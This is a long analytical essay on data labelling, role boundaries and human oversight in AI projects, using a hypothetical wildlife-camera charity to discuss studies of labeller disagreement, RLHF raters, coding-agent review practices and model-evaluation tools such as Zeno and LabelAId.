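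| | Whole animal (140) | Part of the animal (60) | No animal (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The contractor sends the charity only the majority's labels, which mark 200 pictures as showing the animal and 800 as not. The file doesn't show that Ben disagreed about 60 of those 200. Because he matched the majority on 940 pictures, he scores 94% while the others score 100%, which makes him look careless. If he wants a better score, he will start marking tails too, and then the individual votes won't show the problem either.

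If Cleo had read the rule as Ben did, the file would have contained 140 animals and looked just as tidy, and Ada would have had the poor score. If a large pool of labellers were split evenly between the two readings, and three were chosen at random for each picture, about 30 of the 60 would be marked and the other 30 would not. The model would then learn from contradictory examples.

Extra votes make the labels more consistent but don't solve this, because the labels follow the more common reading of the rule, which may not be the one the coordinator needs. If 60% of the pool reads the rule as Ada does, a panel of three will mark a tail 65% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. The coordinator might well want an alert for a tail, since it could be the only sign of the animal that night.

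Majority voting is much better at removing slips. If the rule were clear and each of the three labellers got a random 6% of the pictures wrong, the majority would be wrong on only about 10 pictures in 1,000, because two people would have to slip on the same one. Slips are scattered across all kinds of picture, whereas Ben's 60 disagreements all concern partial animals and go the same way, so anyone comparing the pictures with the three votes could probably spot the pattern in minutes. The contractor should therefore keep the individual votes. Asking a senior person to settle the 60 pictures would help only if she also rewrote the rule, because otherwise the next labeller will have the same trouble.

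### Recording how the labels came about

Researchers have proposed standard checklists for describing a finished dataset. A checklist for this one might give the number of pictures, labellers and animals but leave out the disagreement about tails. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, argue for documenting how data is produced instead. On the reserve, this record could include Ben's question about tails, the answer he got and the date the rule changed.

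They developed this approach with data workers at two companies, one in Bulgaria and one in Argentina, that collect and label data for clients. *Documenting Data Production Processes* draws on two and a half years of research, including 33 interviews, five design workshops and prototypes on which the participants commented several times. This is unusually close contact with people whom designers seldom consult. An earlier study, *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021), drew on 34 interviews at two data-processing companies and found that the discretionary decisions behind image data, such as Ben's decision to skip the tails, remained widely undocumented.

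Problems with data may show up much later, in someone else's work. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields, such as predicting wildlife poaching. They describe *data cascades*, in which data problems compound as a project goes on. Analytics India Magazine reports that 92% of the teams had experienced at least one, though this probably means 49 of the 53 people, since the researchers interviewed individuals. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work can involve collectors, annotators and developers, and is often the least prioritised part of building a model.

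The 53 practitioners, who were not labellers, could describe how poor data damaged their projects. But the study can't show whether a labeller had noticed the cause months earlier and kept quiet, or had told someone who ignored it.

### Seventy-five labellers and an absent client

A South Korean study shows more of what labellers notice. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) followed 75 people for three months in 2020 as they labelled objects and actions in 559 hours of television for a government project. Social enterprises had hired them, and many were over 55. Others were women returning to work after a career break or defectors from North Korea. The researchers analysed the labels, interviewed 32 of the labellers and read about 1,100 lines of one group's chat.

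The labellers had 1,763 categories to choose from, and quickly found gaps in them. The list had several species of tree, but ferries were the only ships. Safety helmets counted as fashion items. A soldier's beret belonged under military goods in South Korea, but someone from the North might have called it a hat. One defector searched for "basket", which wasn't a category, and blamed her own knowledge of South Korean words when she found nothing. A labeller with no one to ask can easily mistake a gap in the rules for her own lack of knowledge, and then she has no reason to report it.

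The labellers also knew how the rules affected their choices. Each clip needed at least six labels, and a person in the clip provided several at once, such as gender, age, clothing and job. One labeller said she felt lucky when someone appeared wearing earrings, a necklace and glasses. An engineer who found many neckties in the data might conclude that neckties are common on television, without realising that the quota had encouraged labellers to record them.

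The labellers' age seems to have mattered too. Those over 55 used the label "plum blossom" 253 times, while the younger ones never used it, although they produced about twice as many labels in total. The groups watched different clips, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a majority vote among the younger labellers would probably not have revealed that the label was missing.

Unlike many others, these labellers could ask questions. One asked how to label a reporter wearing a firefighter's uniform. A colleague thought it didn't matter, because the AI would learn the difference from the rest of the data. A manager checked with the project manager and replied that if the man had no microphone in his hand, he should be labelled a firefighter. That rule is easy to apply consistently, but it mislabels a reporter in uniform who isn't holding a microphone. Somebody who knew how the client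 would use the labels could have said whether that was acceptable.

The extended loop that You and colleagues propose connects the labeller, the labelling tool and the community of managers and co-workers. They acknowledge that it leaves out the "orderer", the client who organised the project. The labellers had difficulty understanding the orders, so their communities interpreted the manuals for them. Community leaders also collected questions, and the project manager updated the guidelines. This was better than having nobody to ask, but it meant that managers settled many unclear cases by their own sense of what was reasonable.

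All 75 had been trained in how algorithms learn from labels, so unlike most of the Argentine labellers, they could connect their work with AI. The training made some of the Koreans proud of their work, but it did not cover what happened to their labels afterwards. When ordinary software updates made the labelling tool run more smoothly, some wrongly concluded that the AI was learning from their labels.

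You and colleagues note that this mistake motivated people, and recommend showing workers continuous improvements in the tool. That seems unwise if the workers will misunderstand what has improved. A monthly example of something the model learned from their labels would be more honest, and would also show them which labels caused trouble.

### Labellers for language models

Many labellers now work on language models. They choose the better of two answers, score answers against several criteria, or try to provoke harmful replies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use such judgements to train a model to give answers people prefer.

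Another company often stands between these labellers and the developer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that data-work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers for its model Claude 3. Anthropic made a similar statement about Claude 4. A rater with a question about an instruction may therefore have to ask a company that didn't write it.

Data labellers may even find it hard to learn which companies their work is for. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), members of the workers' union ACMU and the organisation PersonalData.IO met weekly for seven months to map the companies involved in data work. They pooled what each knew from experience, although an employer could have told its workers much of this in an afternoon.

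In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of such an intermediary at IBM. From May 2024 to May 2025, two groups of labellers wrote conversations for testing chatbots that look up passages in documents before answering. A labeller asked a question, checked the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones and corrected its answer before asking the next question. A good test question was hard enough that the chatbot at first answered it badly.

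Seven labellers worked for IBM and could message or meet the researchers. Another 40 worked for an outside firm, and all their instructions, questions and feedback went through its representative.

| | Direct contact | Through an intermediary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay | By the hour | Per accepted conversation |
| Answers corrected per conversation, pilot | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Answers corrected per conversation, main task | 7.0 | 3.0 |
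| Conversations accepted in the final review | 87% | 69% |

In the pilot, both groups wrote questions that were too easy. After the researchers explained what they wanted, both improved, but the group with direct contact improved far more. Part of the difference in the third row arises because the direct-contact group's conversations had nearly twice as many questions. But this group also corrected 92% of the chatbot's answers, against 71% for the other group. The acceptance figures probably understate the gap, since the outside firm had rejected 309 of its 800 conversations before this review.

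The study can't show how much of the gap was due to the intermediary, because direct contact was only one of several differences between the groups. Most of the seven had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside labellers who answered a survey had less than three. Payment per accepted conversation rewards speed, and a rejection could mean redoing the work without pay. The seven also did the final reviewing, which included their own group's conversations.

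Many of the faults in the outside group's early conversations concerned matters that the seven had already raised with the researchers directly. The outside group presumably found the same instructions confusing, but the researchers never received any comments from them on the tutorials. The researchers used the seven's questions to improve the instructions for the other 40. An organiser who hears no complaints about her instructions should first check whether the labellers have a way to complain to her.

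Experience did not always make up for the lack of direct contact. Of the 40 outside labellers, 24 answered the survey. Ten of these had written more than 100 conversations, but three of the ten still gave the steps of the task in the wrong order. All seven labellers with direct contact gave the right order, although some outside labellers rated their own understanding of the technology higher than any of the seven did.

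The labelling tool also displayed automatic hints, for example when a conversation relied on too few passages. People who couldn't ask questions rated these hints as less important (2.9 out of 5) than people with direct contact did (4.3). Perhaps a hint to find more varied passages is useful mainly to someone who knows why variety matters.

### Helping people while they label

If labellers lack context, a tool could try to provide it. *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (Ara, Salemi and colleagues, 2024) began with eight people in disaster management, four of them experts and four trained volunteers whom the study calls beginners. The researchers interviewed the experts about their work and had each beginner sort 1,000 tweets about Hurricane Ian by whether they concerned means of transport, damaged infrastructure, both or neither.

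A tweet belonged under transport only if officials could act on it, for instance by clearing a stranded vehicle from a road. One volunteer chose the transport label because a tweet mentioned a car, then realised that the tweet had nothing to do with the storm. He estimated that he chose labels by keyword about 70% of the time. A labeller who knew how an emergency manager would use the tweet would be less likely to make this mistake. The volunteers also lacked the pictures and links that would have shown what some tweets were about.

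The study suggests caution about letting a senior person settle disputes. In 909 disagreements between an expert and a beginner, the expert was right 459 times, the beginner 392 times and neither 58 times. If the expert's answer had always won, nearly half of these tweets would have been mislabelled. The exact split is uncertain, because the paper doesn't make clear who decided which label was right, and only one expert verified it. Even so, beginners were right too often to dismiss their disagreements as noise.

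The researchers then built a screen that showed which words had misled earlier labellers, with an explanation of each tweet's hidden context. Thirteen new volunteers tried this screen and two others, one that highlighted relevant words and one that showed AI-written arguments for and against a label. Each volunteer answered 40 yes-or-no questions with each screen.

| | Highlighted words | Arguments | Context |
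|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Average time in minutes | 17 | 25 | 23 |
| "Helps me learn" what I could overlook (out of 7) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The volunteers clearly preferred the context screen, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate than the other screens did. Guessing would have given 50%. Earlier beginners had got these tweets wrong, so a low score is understandable. On the other hand, the researchers had written the context using the earlier labellers' explanations of the same tweets, an advantage no real project would have. Nobody worked without help, so all three screens may have helped a little, or none may have.

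*LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a simpler kind of help. In the study, 34 newcomers marked features in street images that matter to people with disabilities, such as obstacles and *curb ramps*, the slopes between a pavement and the road. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without prompts. When a model flagged a possible mistake, a window prompted the participant to double-check the label and showed a tip, such as not to mark driveways as curb ramps. Participants could then keep the label, remove it or look at common mistakes.

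| Correct labels | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curb ramps | 454 of 477 (95%) | 436 of 923 (47%) |
| Everything else | 864 of 1,006 (86%) | 911 of 1,168 (78%) |
| Total | 1,318 of 1,483 (89%) | 1,347 of 2,091 (64%) |

The two groups produced almost the same number of correct labels, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from marking real features. The group with prompts made 579 fewer mistakes, and curb ramps account for 464 of that difference. One participant had been marking driveways until she opened the page of common mistakes halfway through, which she said "totally shifted my perspective". The system may have helped most by clearly stating one rule when people were breaking it.

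There were only 172 prompts, so even if each had removed a wrong label, they would explain less than a third of the difference. People may have applied the tips to later pictures, but quiz scores improved equally in both groups, so there is little sign that they learned more in general. Li and colleagues suggest that feeling watched may have contributed. Eight of the 17 people with prompts said they felt observed by an AI, and nobody in the other group did. The group with prompts also took longer, averaging 47 minutes against 38. This gap in time wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 34 people could easily miss a real one of that size.

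AI can also help after people have labelled the data. Ara and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Brachman and colleagues that looks for items the majority labelled wrongly. They say it helped users resolve conflicts faster and more accurately. This should work well for slips, but it can't settle the question of Ben's tails, which has no right answer until the coordinator decides what she wants.

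Two older approaches that Ara and colleagues mention suit that problem better. A 2017 tool called Revolt uses disagreements among crowdworkers to identify ambiguous concepts. Kairam and Heer (2016) looked for groups of labellers who answer alike, which can reveal sources of disagreement that neither one person's answers nor the combined result would show. With the charity's pictures, their method would put Ada and Cleo in one group and Ben in another, and someone could then ask why they differed.

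### What to withhold

Organisers sometimes have good reasons for telling labellers less, because detailed instructions can bias the answers when the aim is to learn what people think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 explanation that it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The paper interprets this as treating the crowdworkers' judgements as evidence, whereas other companies might want raters to apply the company's own standard.

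*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, selected raters who agreed 76% of the time. If people really do differ about what is helpful, the lower figure may reflect their views more faithfully. The charity, though, needs everyone to apply the same rule about tails. It isn't trying to learn how the public feels about them, so it has nothing to gain by keeping the rule vague.

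Showing a labeller the model's guess may anchor her, as it may anchor an error reviewer. *LabelAId* avoided this by prompting people only after they had placed a label. On obstacles and surface problems, where most of its prompts were wrong, participants kept their own label 83% and 73% of the time, respectively. Colleagues' answers can have a similar influence. You et al. saw labellers consult and even imitate one another, so some of the agreement in such a group isn't independent. It would be better for Ben to answer before discussing the tails with Ada.

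Knowing the purpose can also bias people. If the coordinator told the labellers that a missed animal is as bad as 50 wasted drives, they might mark every doubtful goat, and the false alarms of the old rule would return. An "unsure" button would let labellers report doubtful cases without marking them as animals, so this risk is a better reason to add the button than to hide the purpose. The task designers who feared that warnings about disturbing content would influence answers had a similar worry, but leaving out those warnings can harm the workers as well as the data.

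Confidentiality justifies withholding particular facts. The charity shouldn't give an outside contractor the locations of its cameras, because poachers could use them. A company may have reason to conceal a product it hasn't announced. An organiser can still tell labellers that the labels will train an alert system and that a visible tail should count.

The experiments don't establish that labellers do better when they know the purpose. A fairly cheap test would be to explain it to a random half of them and then compare both halves' labels with carefully checked ones. The case for telling labellers why their answers were rejected is stronger, especially where a rejection costs them money. If the contractor told Ben that it had marked him down for leaving out tails, he could change his answers or point out that none of the examples had shown a tail.

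## Do the boundaries between roles hold in practice?

Ben's disagreement about tails is useful only if someone tells the coordinator about it and then brings her answer back to him. When we list roles and what each needs to know, we assume that this kind of exchange happens, that each role is a separate person, and that nobody is missing. Interviews with people who build AI systems, supervise them or supply their data give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

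### What gets lost between roles

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* shows the information that gets lost when data scientists hand a model to the software engineers who fit it into a larger program and the operations staff who run and monitor it. In 20 interviews between November 2019 and July 2020, the researchers collected 140 cases where a wrong assumption had caused problems, and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on.

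| What the missing information concerned | Share of the 232 | Most common gap |
|---|---:|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases and specifications |
| The computers it runs on | 16% | Logs, user feedback and other records of use |
| Its task and purpose | 15% | The business goal |
| The raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected it |
| The software engineers' tools | 9% | Programming languages and code libraries |
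| The data it receives in use | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data |
| The training data | 6% | How someone had prepared it |

Records of use account for 20 of the 232. One data scientist said they could not reproduce bad predictions without the input data. The charity's engineer would have the same problem without the goat picture.

The researchers then asked 31 people, 15 of them from the interviews, how important it was to share each kind of information. They also asked the interviewees to suggest people in all three roles, but most couldn't name anyone in operations on their team. On the reserve, operations work includes noticing when a camera stops sending pictures. If nobody has this job, the engineer has no one to ask for logs, even if she knows exactly which ones she needs.

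Of the three survey items about the computers a model runs on, records of use got the most "not important" answers, although interviewees had reported the most trouble with them. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of operations staff among the respondents. They may be right, but their figures don't really support that explanation. Only three of the five people in the group that included operations staff rated these records important, compared with 22 of the 26 data scientists and software engineers. The group of five also included managers, so the survey can't show what operations staff thought.

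The 140 actual failures are more informative than the ratings, because most respondents rated nearly everything important. But the researchers left out any problem that sharing information would not have solved, so the study can't show what proportion of failures come from poor communication.

Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, mostly in social security. They coded who did what at each stage of a project and counted how often the interviewees mentioned each role. The interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, end-users 107 times and policy-makers 92 times. They mentioned data subjects, who were citizens in ten of the 11 projects, only 22 times.

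Many of the misunderstandings between developers and the people who used the results arose once a system was in use. One adviser said policy-makers struggled to understand what a "true positive" meant in a fraud-detection system. The system might correctly flag an irregular claim, but the claimant might have cheated or been unable to fill in the form. An inspector who doesn't know this may treat a correct flag as proof of fraud.

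Developers lacked information too. They chose which facts about citizens a model would use and how to balance its errors, often without guidance from people who knew the subject. One developer said that his team didn't monitor what municipalities did with the results. Some managers couldn't help, because they relied on the developers to say when a model was good enough. Developers need to know how bad it is to accuse an innocent person, which they wouldn't learn from the glossary of technical terms that would help the inspector.

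The counts are weaker evidence than these accounts. The 11 interviewees were five managers, three advisers and three developers, and one of the three parts of the interview was about development, so they would naturally talk about developers a lot. Dankloff and colleagues also warn that their method counted remarks that citizens were missing from a project as mentions of citizens, so citizens may have been involved even less than the 22 mentions suggest. On the other hand, interviewees may have forgotten some of the people who took part.

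### One person, several roles

Dankloff and colleagues found that a job title can hide part of someone's work. A developer who decides which facts might predict fraud is also acting as an adviser on social security, perhaps without knowing much about the subject. They therefore describe the person, her role, her skills and the task separately.

AI tools seem to be mixing jobs further. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), some product managers used AI to build prototypes, and several expected the line between their work and the engineers' to blur. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) reports a similar blurring between designers and people in neighbouring roles, which made some designers anxious about their professional identity. People interviewed for *The impact of artificial intelligence on enterprise software user roles* (2026) also expected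 distinctions between roles to diminish, though their expectations don't show that this has happened.

The clearest account of one person doing several of these jobs comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026. The researchers interviewed 17 people who used AI agents to write software, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day. The interviewers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight:

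| Oversight work | What developers did | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed files the agent must never delete | Organiser |
| Planning with the agent | Agreed on a design and split the job into small parts | Organiser and daily user |
| Monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log, though rarely | Error reviewer |
| Review afterwards | Compared the old and new code, ran tests and asked for corrections | Error reviewer |

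The last column is a judgement, since the researchers didn't use these roles. They do suggest that programmers are becoming "developer-managers", for whom overseeing code matters more than writing it.

Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent might change several other places, so they felt they had to read everything again. Many relied on four shortcuts instead:

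- If the agent's plan looked good, they assumed that it had followed the plan.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and output for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Not everyone worked like this all the time. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked.

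The shortcuts make sense for a daily user, who wants to finish her work and needs a brief account of what the agent did. But as a reviewer, the same person needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. And because she wrote the plan as an organiser, she may find it hard to notice what it left out.

Suppose the charity's engineer asks an agent to stop goats from setting off alerts. The agent writes code that discards any picture with a goat, and a test that uses a picture of a goat on its own. The code follows the plan and passes the test. But if the rare animal walks past a goat, nobody receives an alert. The engineer will probably approve the code if she checks it only against her request. A ranger who knows that the two animals drink at the same well might have asked for a test with both in the picture.

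The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping. They eventually described them as imperfect but necessary for reviewing code well enough, and the shortcuts are no doubt necessary for developers who don't have time to review all their code thoroughly. The interviews can't show whether the reviews were good enough, because nobody counted the errors that developers missed.

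According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of shared code have found that many changes written by agents receive no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked changes written by agents after people had accepted them into a project. Within 30 days, 4.5% had needed a verified fix, 1.62 times the rate for changes written by people. The information available at acceptance differed only slightly between the changes that later needed a fix and the rest, and the researchers conclude that somebody has to read the code. This research doesn't test the four shortcuts directly, and the 4.5% counts only faults that someone found and fixed, but the findings suggest that skimming summaries is a poor substitute for reading the code.

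The interview study covers 17 experienced users at well-resourced firms, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. The users usually gave agents small jobs that took up to about a minute, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. Monitoring would matter more if an agent worked for hours.

### People the map leaves out

Citizens were on the list of roles in the Dutch projects, though few interviewees mentioned them. Other people influence AI systems without appearing on any list. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 people by video for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers.

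The researchers judged each person's position by three conditions that build on one another. She should know how she contributes to AI, be able to agree or refuse, and have some say in what happens as a result. Several participants, to whom the researchers gave pseudonyms, described how at least one of these was missing:

| Participant | How she contributed | What she lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrina | Moderated an online community as a volunteer | A way to refuse the use of its data for AI without leaving the community |
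| Fiona | Moderated violent videos as a paid job | The knowledge that her work was training an AI system, and a fair warning about the videos |
| Katie | Labelled pictures for small payments | The purpose of the labels, which she began to question when she had to tag photographs of border crossings |
| Maddie | Published research blogs | Any say in whether companies trained models on them |

Katie was a data labeller, and Fiona was in effect one too, although she didn't know it. Sabrina and Maddie are harder to classify, because neither labelled data for a client, and they don't become affected persons just because a model learned from their words or their community's.

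Some people held several roles at once. Sabrina was a moderator and a researcher, and her research was how she knew about the training when many of her fellow moderators did not. Katie became an activist for data rights. Maddie built models from public datasets and wrote articles for the public about how language models worked. She knew what data contributors needed to know but had no practical way to tell them. She admitted that writing the articles felt hollow because she couldn't tell whether they reached the people whose data she used.

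Another participant, Falen, had a much better experience. She used her clinical expertise to label conversations for a mental-health company, knew what the labels were for and could refuse a session that was too distressing. So the arrangements Fiona lacked are possible, at least when a company employs a small number of experts. It is less clear how to offer them to everyone who has written something online. Maddie thought platforms could let each person opt in or out. Sabrina agreed that this was possible but thought companies had no reason to do it.

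Ajmani and colleagues studied only three people from each group, so they can't say how common any of these experiences is. They recruited through channels such as researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and forums for moderators, and required some involvement in AI in the previous two years. Someone who didn't know that her posts had trained a model would have had little reason to reply. The study therefore probably misses the least informed contributors, and its information about them probably comes mainly from others.

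The herder who keeps his goats beside a camera at night may also be a secondary stakeholder of the charity. He has no contract with it, never sees an alert and isn't someone the cameras are meant to detect. But his goats cause many of the false alarms, and the rangers who answer them probably wake him up. If somebody told him about the camera, he might move the goats or explain when they would be there. A coordinator who consulted only the five people on her list would not ask him.

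### Should roles belong to people or to tasks?

The charity can organise the work by giving each person a role and providing what that role needs. Everyone then knows who the reviewer is, and the charity can train her and hold her accountable. Alternatively, it can list the tasks, decide what each requires, and find somebody to do it. One person may do several tasks, but she gets different information for each. This avoids the problem Suresh and colleagues saw in single labels, which combine what a person knows with what she needs.

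The difference matters if the charity loses its reviewer and its labeller, and the ranger takes over their work. As before, she answers all 270 daytime alerts and 30 of the 400 at night. That leaves 370 night alerts unanswered, about 28 of which show the rare animal.

Suppose the charity adds the new duties to her role and lets her do everything on one screen. She has already dismissed the 370 alerts, so the quickest way to finish is to mark them all as false alarms and label the pictures as empty. If she did, she would be right about 342 of them, or 92%. But she would label about 28 of the 30 night pictures that show the animal as empty. A model trained on those labels could become worse at finding the animal in the dark.

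She hasn't been careless as a ranger. Staying at home was a sensible way to use her time, but it says very little about what was in the picture. Dividing the work into tasks makes this easier to see:

| Task | What she needs in front of her | What could bias her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an alert | The picture, the place and how often such alerts are right | Very little, since she wants anything that helps her choose |
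| Review an alert | The picture and the ones taken before and after it | The model's confidence, and her own decision not to drive |
| Label a picture | The picture and the labelling rules | Whether it raised an alert |

Hiding the model's answer and mixing in other pictures would help, as with a separate reviewer, but the ranger may still remember the alert from her phone. If she tends to mistake a young animal for a goat, she will make the same mistake in all three tasks, even if separate screens keep the information apart, because there is no second person to give an opinion.

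Some tasks therefore need a different person. A second ranger could look through the 370 pictures in about three hours. Even if she overlooked one animal in five, about six would remain mislabelled instead of 28. The first ranger could do the same for her colleague's alerts, so neither would need a new job title. The charity would only need a rule that rangers don't review alerts they dismissed themselves.

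Software teams already use rules of this kind. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes one on GitHub, a platform where people share code and approve changes to it. A user who asks GitHub's agent for a change can't approve that change. The rule applies to the task, so it covers junior developers and the head of the team alike.

Such a rule can fail if the record of who did a task is misleading. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes this problem at a start-up where he is the technical lead. AI agents reviewed colleagues' code and submitted approvals through his account. The platform recorded the same approval whether he had made the decision himself or left it to the agent. He kept no separate record, so nobody could tell afterwards which changes a person had decided to accept. The charity would have the same problem if both rangers used one login.

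A list of tasks also needs people's names and working hours. Checking 500 pictures that raised no alert takes about as long as two drives, and a busy ranger will nearly always choose the drives. If the list says only that "a ranger" should do the check, both rangers may leave it to the other. If the ranger who does it finds an animal the system missed but has no authority to change the settings or call anyone who can, she will be in the same position as the bank employees who had to answer for decisions they couldn't change.

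It seems best for a small charity to assign information and permissions by task, then name one person for each task on each shift. This takes more planning than handing out job titles, and it would make little difference in a team where everyone does only one job. The two rangers would also have to agree on what counts as the animal, since a second opinion based on a different reading of the rules could introduce new errors.

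Listing tasks also makes it easier to notice when somebody is missing. Dankloff and colleagues' framework lets users mark any person, skill, task or exchange of information as absent. If the charity's list included "find out why one camera keeps raising false alarms", the coordinator might see that nobody on the staff could do it and go to talk to the herder. She would still have to think of the task first, and the suggestion would probably have to come from the engineer, who can count the false alarms from each camera.

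## Do tools designed from role interviews work?

The charity's coordinator could interview the ranger, the reviewer, the labeller, the engineer and even the herder, and still pay for software that helps none of them. After an interviewee describes a difficulty, the researchers decide what she needs, turn that need into a requirement, build a feature to meet it, and try the feature out on somebody. They can misunderstand her at any of these steps, and only a good test would reveal the mistake.

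### From a vague complaint to a feature

Zeno is a tool for checking how a model behaves on particular kinds of input. In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) began by interviewing 18 people who develop machine-learning systems or run small companies that do. All 18 worked on improving overall scores such as accuracy, but one said that when a product with a good score ships, "it doesn't work nearly as well."

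In 12 of the 18 teams, customer-service staff passed users' complaints on to the engineers, who found them hard to reproduce. Most were single examples or broad descriptions, rather like the ranger's "another false alarm last night". This difficulty can be followed all the way to a test:

| Step | In the Zeno study | On the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Engineers can't reproduce vague complaints | "Another false alarm last night" |
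| Need | To find out whether a complaint is part of a pattern | Do goats often set off alerts at night? |
| Requirement | People can define and measure many kinds of model behaviour | The engineer can examine night pictures of goats separately |
| Feature | Saved groups of inputs, each with a minimum score | A group called "goats at night" that must reach 90% |
| Test | Four people examine models they work with | The engineer looks for the cause of the ranger's complaint |

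The second row is an interpretation, because the paper goes straight from the interview findings to the requirements.

Cabrera and colleagues call a saved group a *slice* and its minimum score a *behavioural unit test*. Suppose 1,000 of the charity's 10,000 pictures show goats at night, and 260 of these set off alerts. The system is then right on 74% of the slice, although it is right on 94.9% of all the pictures. If the engineer requires 90% for this slice, Zeno marks in red any version of the model that scores lower. It also warns her if a slice's score drops from one version to the next.

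She can make a slice only from features that somebody or something has recorded. Zeno can run code that measures how dark each picture is, but she would probably still need the error reviewer's notes to separate the goats.

The four people who tested Zeno found weaknesses in real models. One was auditing a model that detects lesions in breast scans, which was 80% accurate overall, and found that it did significantly worse on dense tissue. The participant's own scripts had not revealed this. A researcher without technical training searched a large collection of AI-generated images for prompts containing "scientist", and every image in the results showed a man.

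However, none of the four started from a customer's complaint, the difficulty that 12 teams had described. The accounts of the sessions don't mention anyone setting a minimum score for a slice either. Each session lasted an hour, including an interview of 15 to 30 minutes at the start, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that this was too short to show how well people could follow a model over time. Nobody tested whether Zeno helps an engineer who has only a vague complaint to go on, though it may well do so.

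Zeno's makers also wanted it to help people who don't program, because 14 of the 18 interviewees had trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and others. At one company, managers often relied on a single score, although clients needed different balances between misses and false alarms. The charity's coordinator could easily make the same mistake. Zeno can export its results as a report, but the study didn't test whether reading one helps managers make better decisions.

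### Who asked for the tool and who tried it

Four other tools make useful comparisons. *Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) provides charts that engineers can use while programming and then share as web pages with colleagues who don't program. *Angler* helps a translation team at Apple decide which possible errors are worth paying professional translators to examine. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, which groups written reports of a model's mistakes so that engineers can look for patterns. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) helps volunteers who moderate online communities by using a model to predict which posts they will disagree about, so that several moderators can vote on them.

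| Tool | Interviewed before the design | What the researchers built | Who tested it | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 18 people who develop models or run small AI companies | Groups of similar inputs, with a minimum score for each | 4 people, on models they developed or audited | Opinions, and weaknesses found |
| Symphony | 9 people in various roles at Apple, then 31 in design sessions | Charts of data and models that colleagues can share | 3 teams from the design sessions | Opinions, and data problems found |
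| Angler | 13 machine-learning practitioners at Apple | Groups of sentences that a model may translate badly | 3 engineers and 4 people in user-experience roles | How people set priorities |
| Deblinder | Nobody | A map of the reasons people gave for a model's mistakes | 10 AI practitioners, 8 of them doctoral students | Opinions, patterns found, and the score of a retrained model |
| Venire | 8 moderators | Votes on posts that may divide moderators | 6 moderators, 5 of whom had been interviewed | Opinions, and the consistency of simulated decisions |

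Four of the five tools are mainly for people who build or improve models. The fifth, Venire, is for moderators, who are error reviewers of a kind because they check what other people have posted. None of the tools is for data labellers.

Five of the moderators who tested Venire had also been interviewed for it, so they could say whether the finished tool matched what they had asked for. But they had helped to choose the design, so their feedback is weaker evidence that it would suit anyone else. *Angler*'s interviewees, by contrast, worked mostly on other kinds of model, such as image classifiers, while its testers worked on translation. Even so, the researchers had consulted a translation team throughout the design, so the testers may not have been entirely new to the idea.

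The tests also left out an obstacle that interviewees had complained about, which was setting up the tool. A participant in the Symphony interviews said of such tools, "if it takes longer than 5-10 minutes, I am not going to" use one straight away. Before the Symphony tests, the researchers sent each team a file that loaded the team's data and displayed suitable charts. Zeno's makers also helped their testers set up Zeno. This help is understandable in an hour-long session, but people may never start using a tool if somebody else has to prepare it first.

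Symphony did reveal a serious mistake in one team's large collection of app icons, which was used to train and test a model. A participant expected duplicates but thought the team's precautions kept them from appearing in both the training and the test data. The participant said the team "were cheating" after Symphony showed that a significant number appeared in both.

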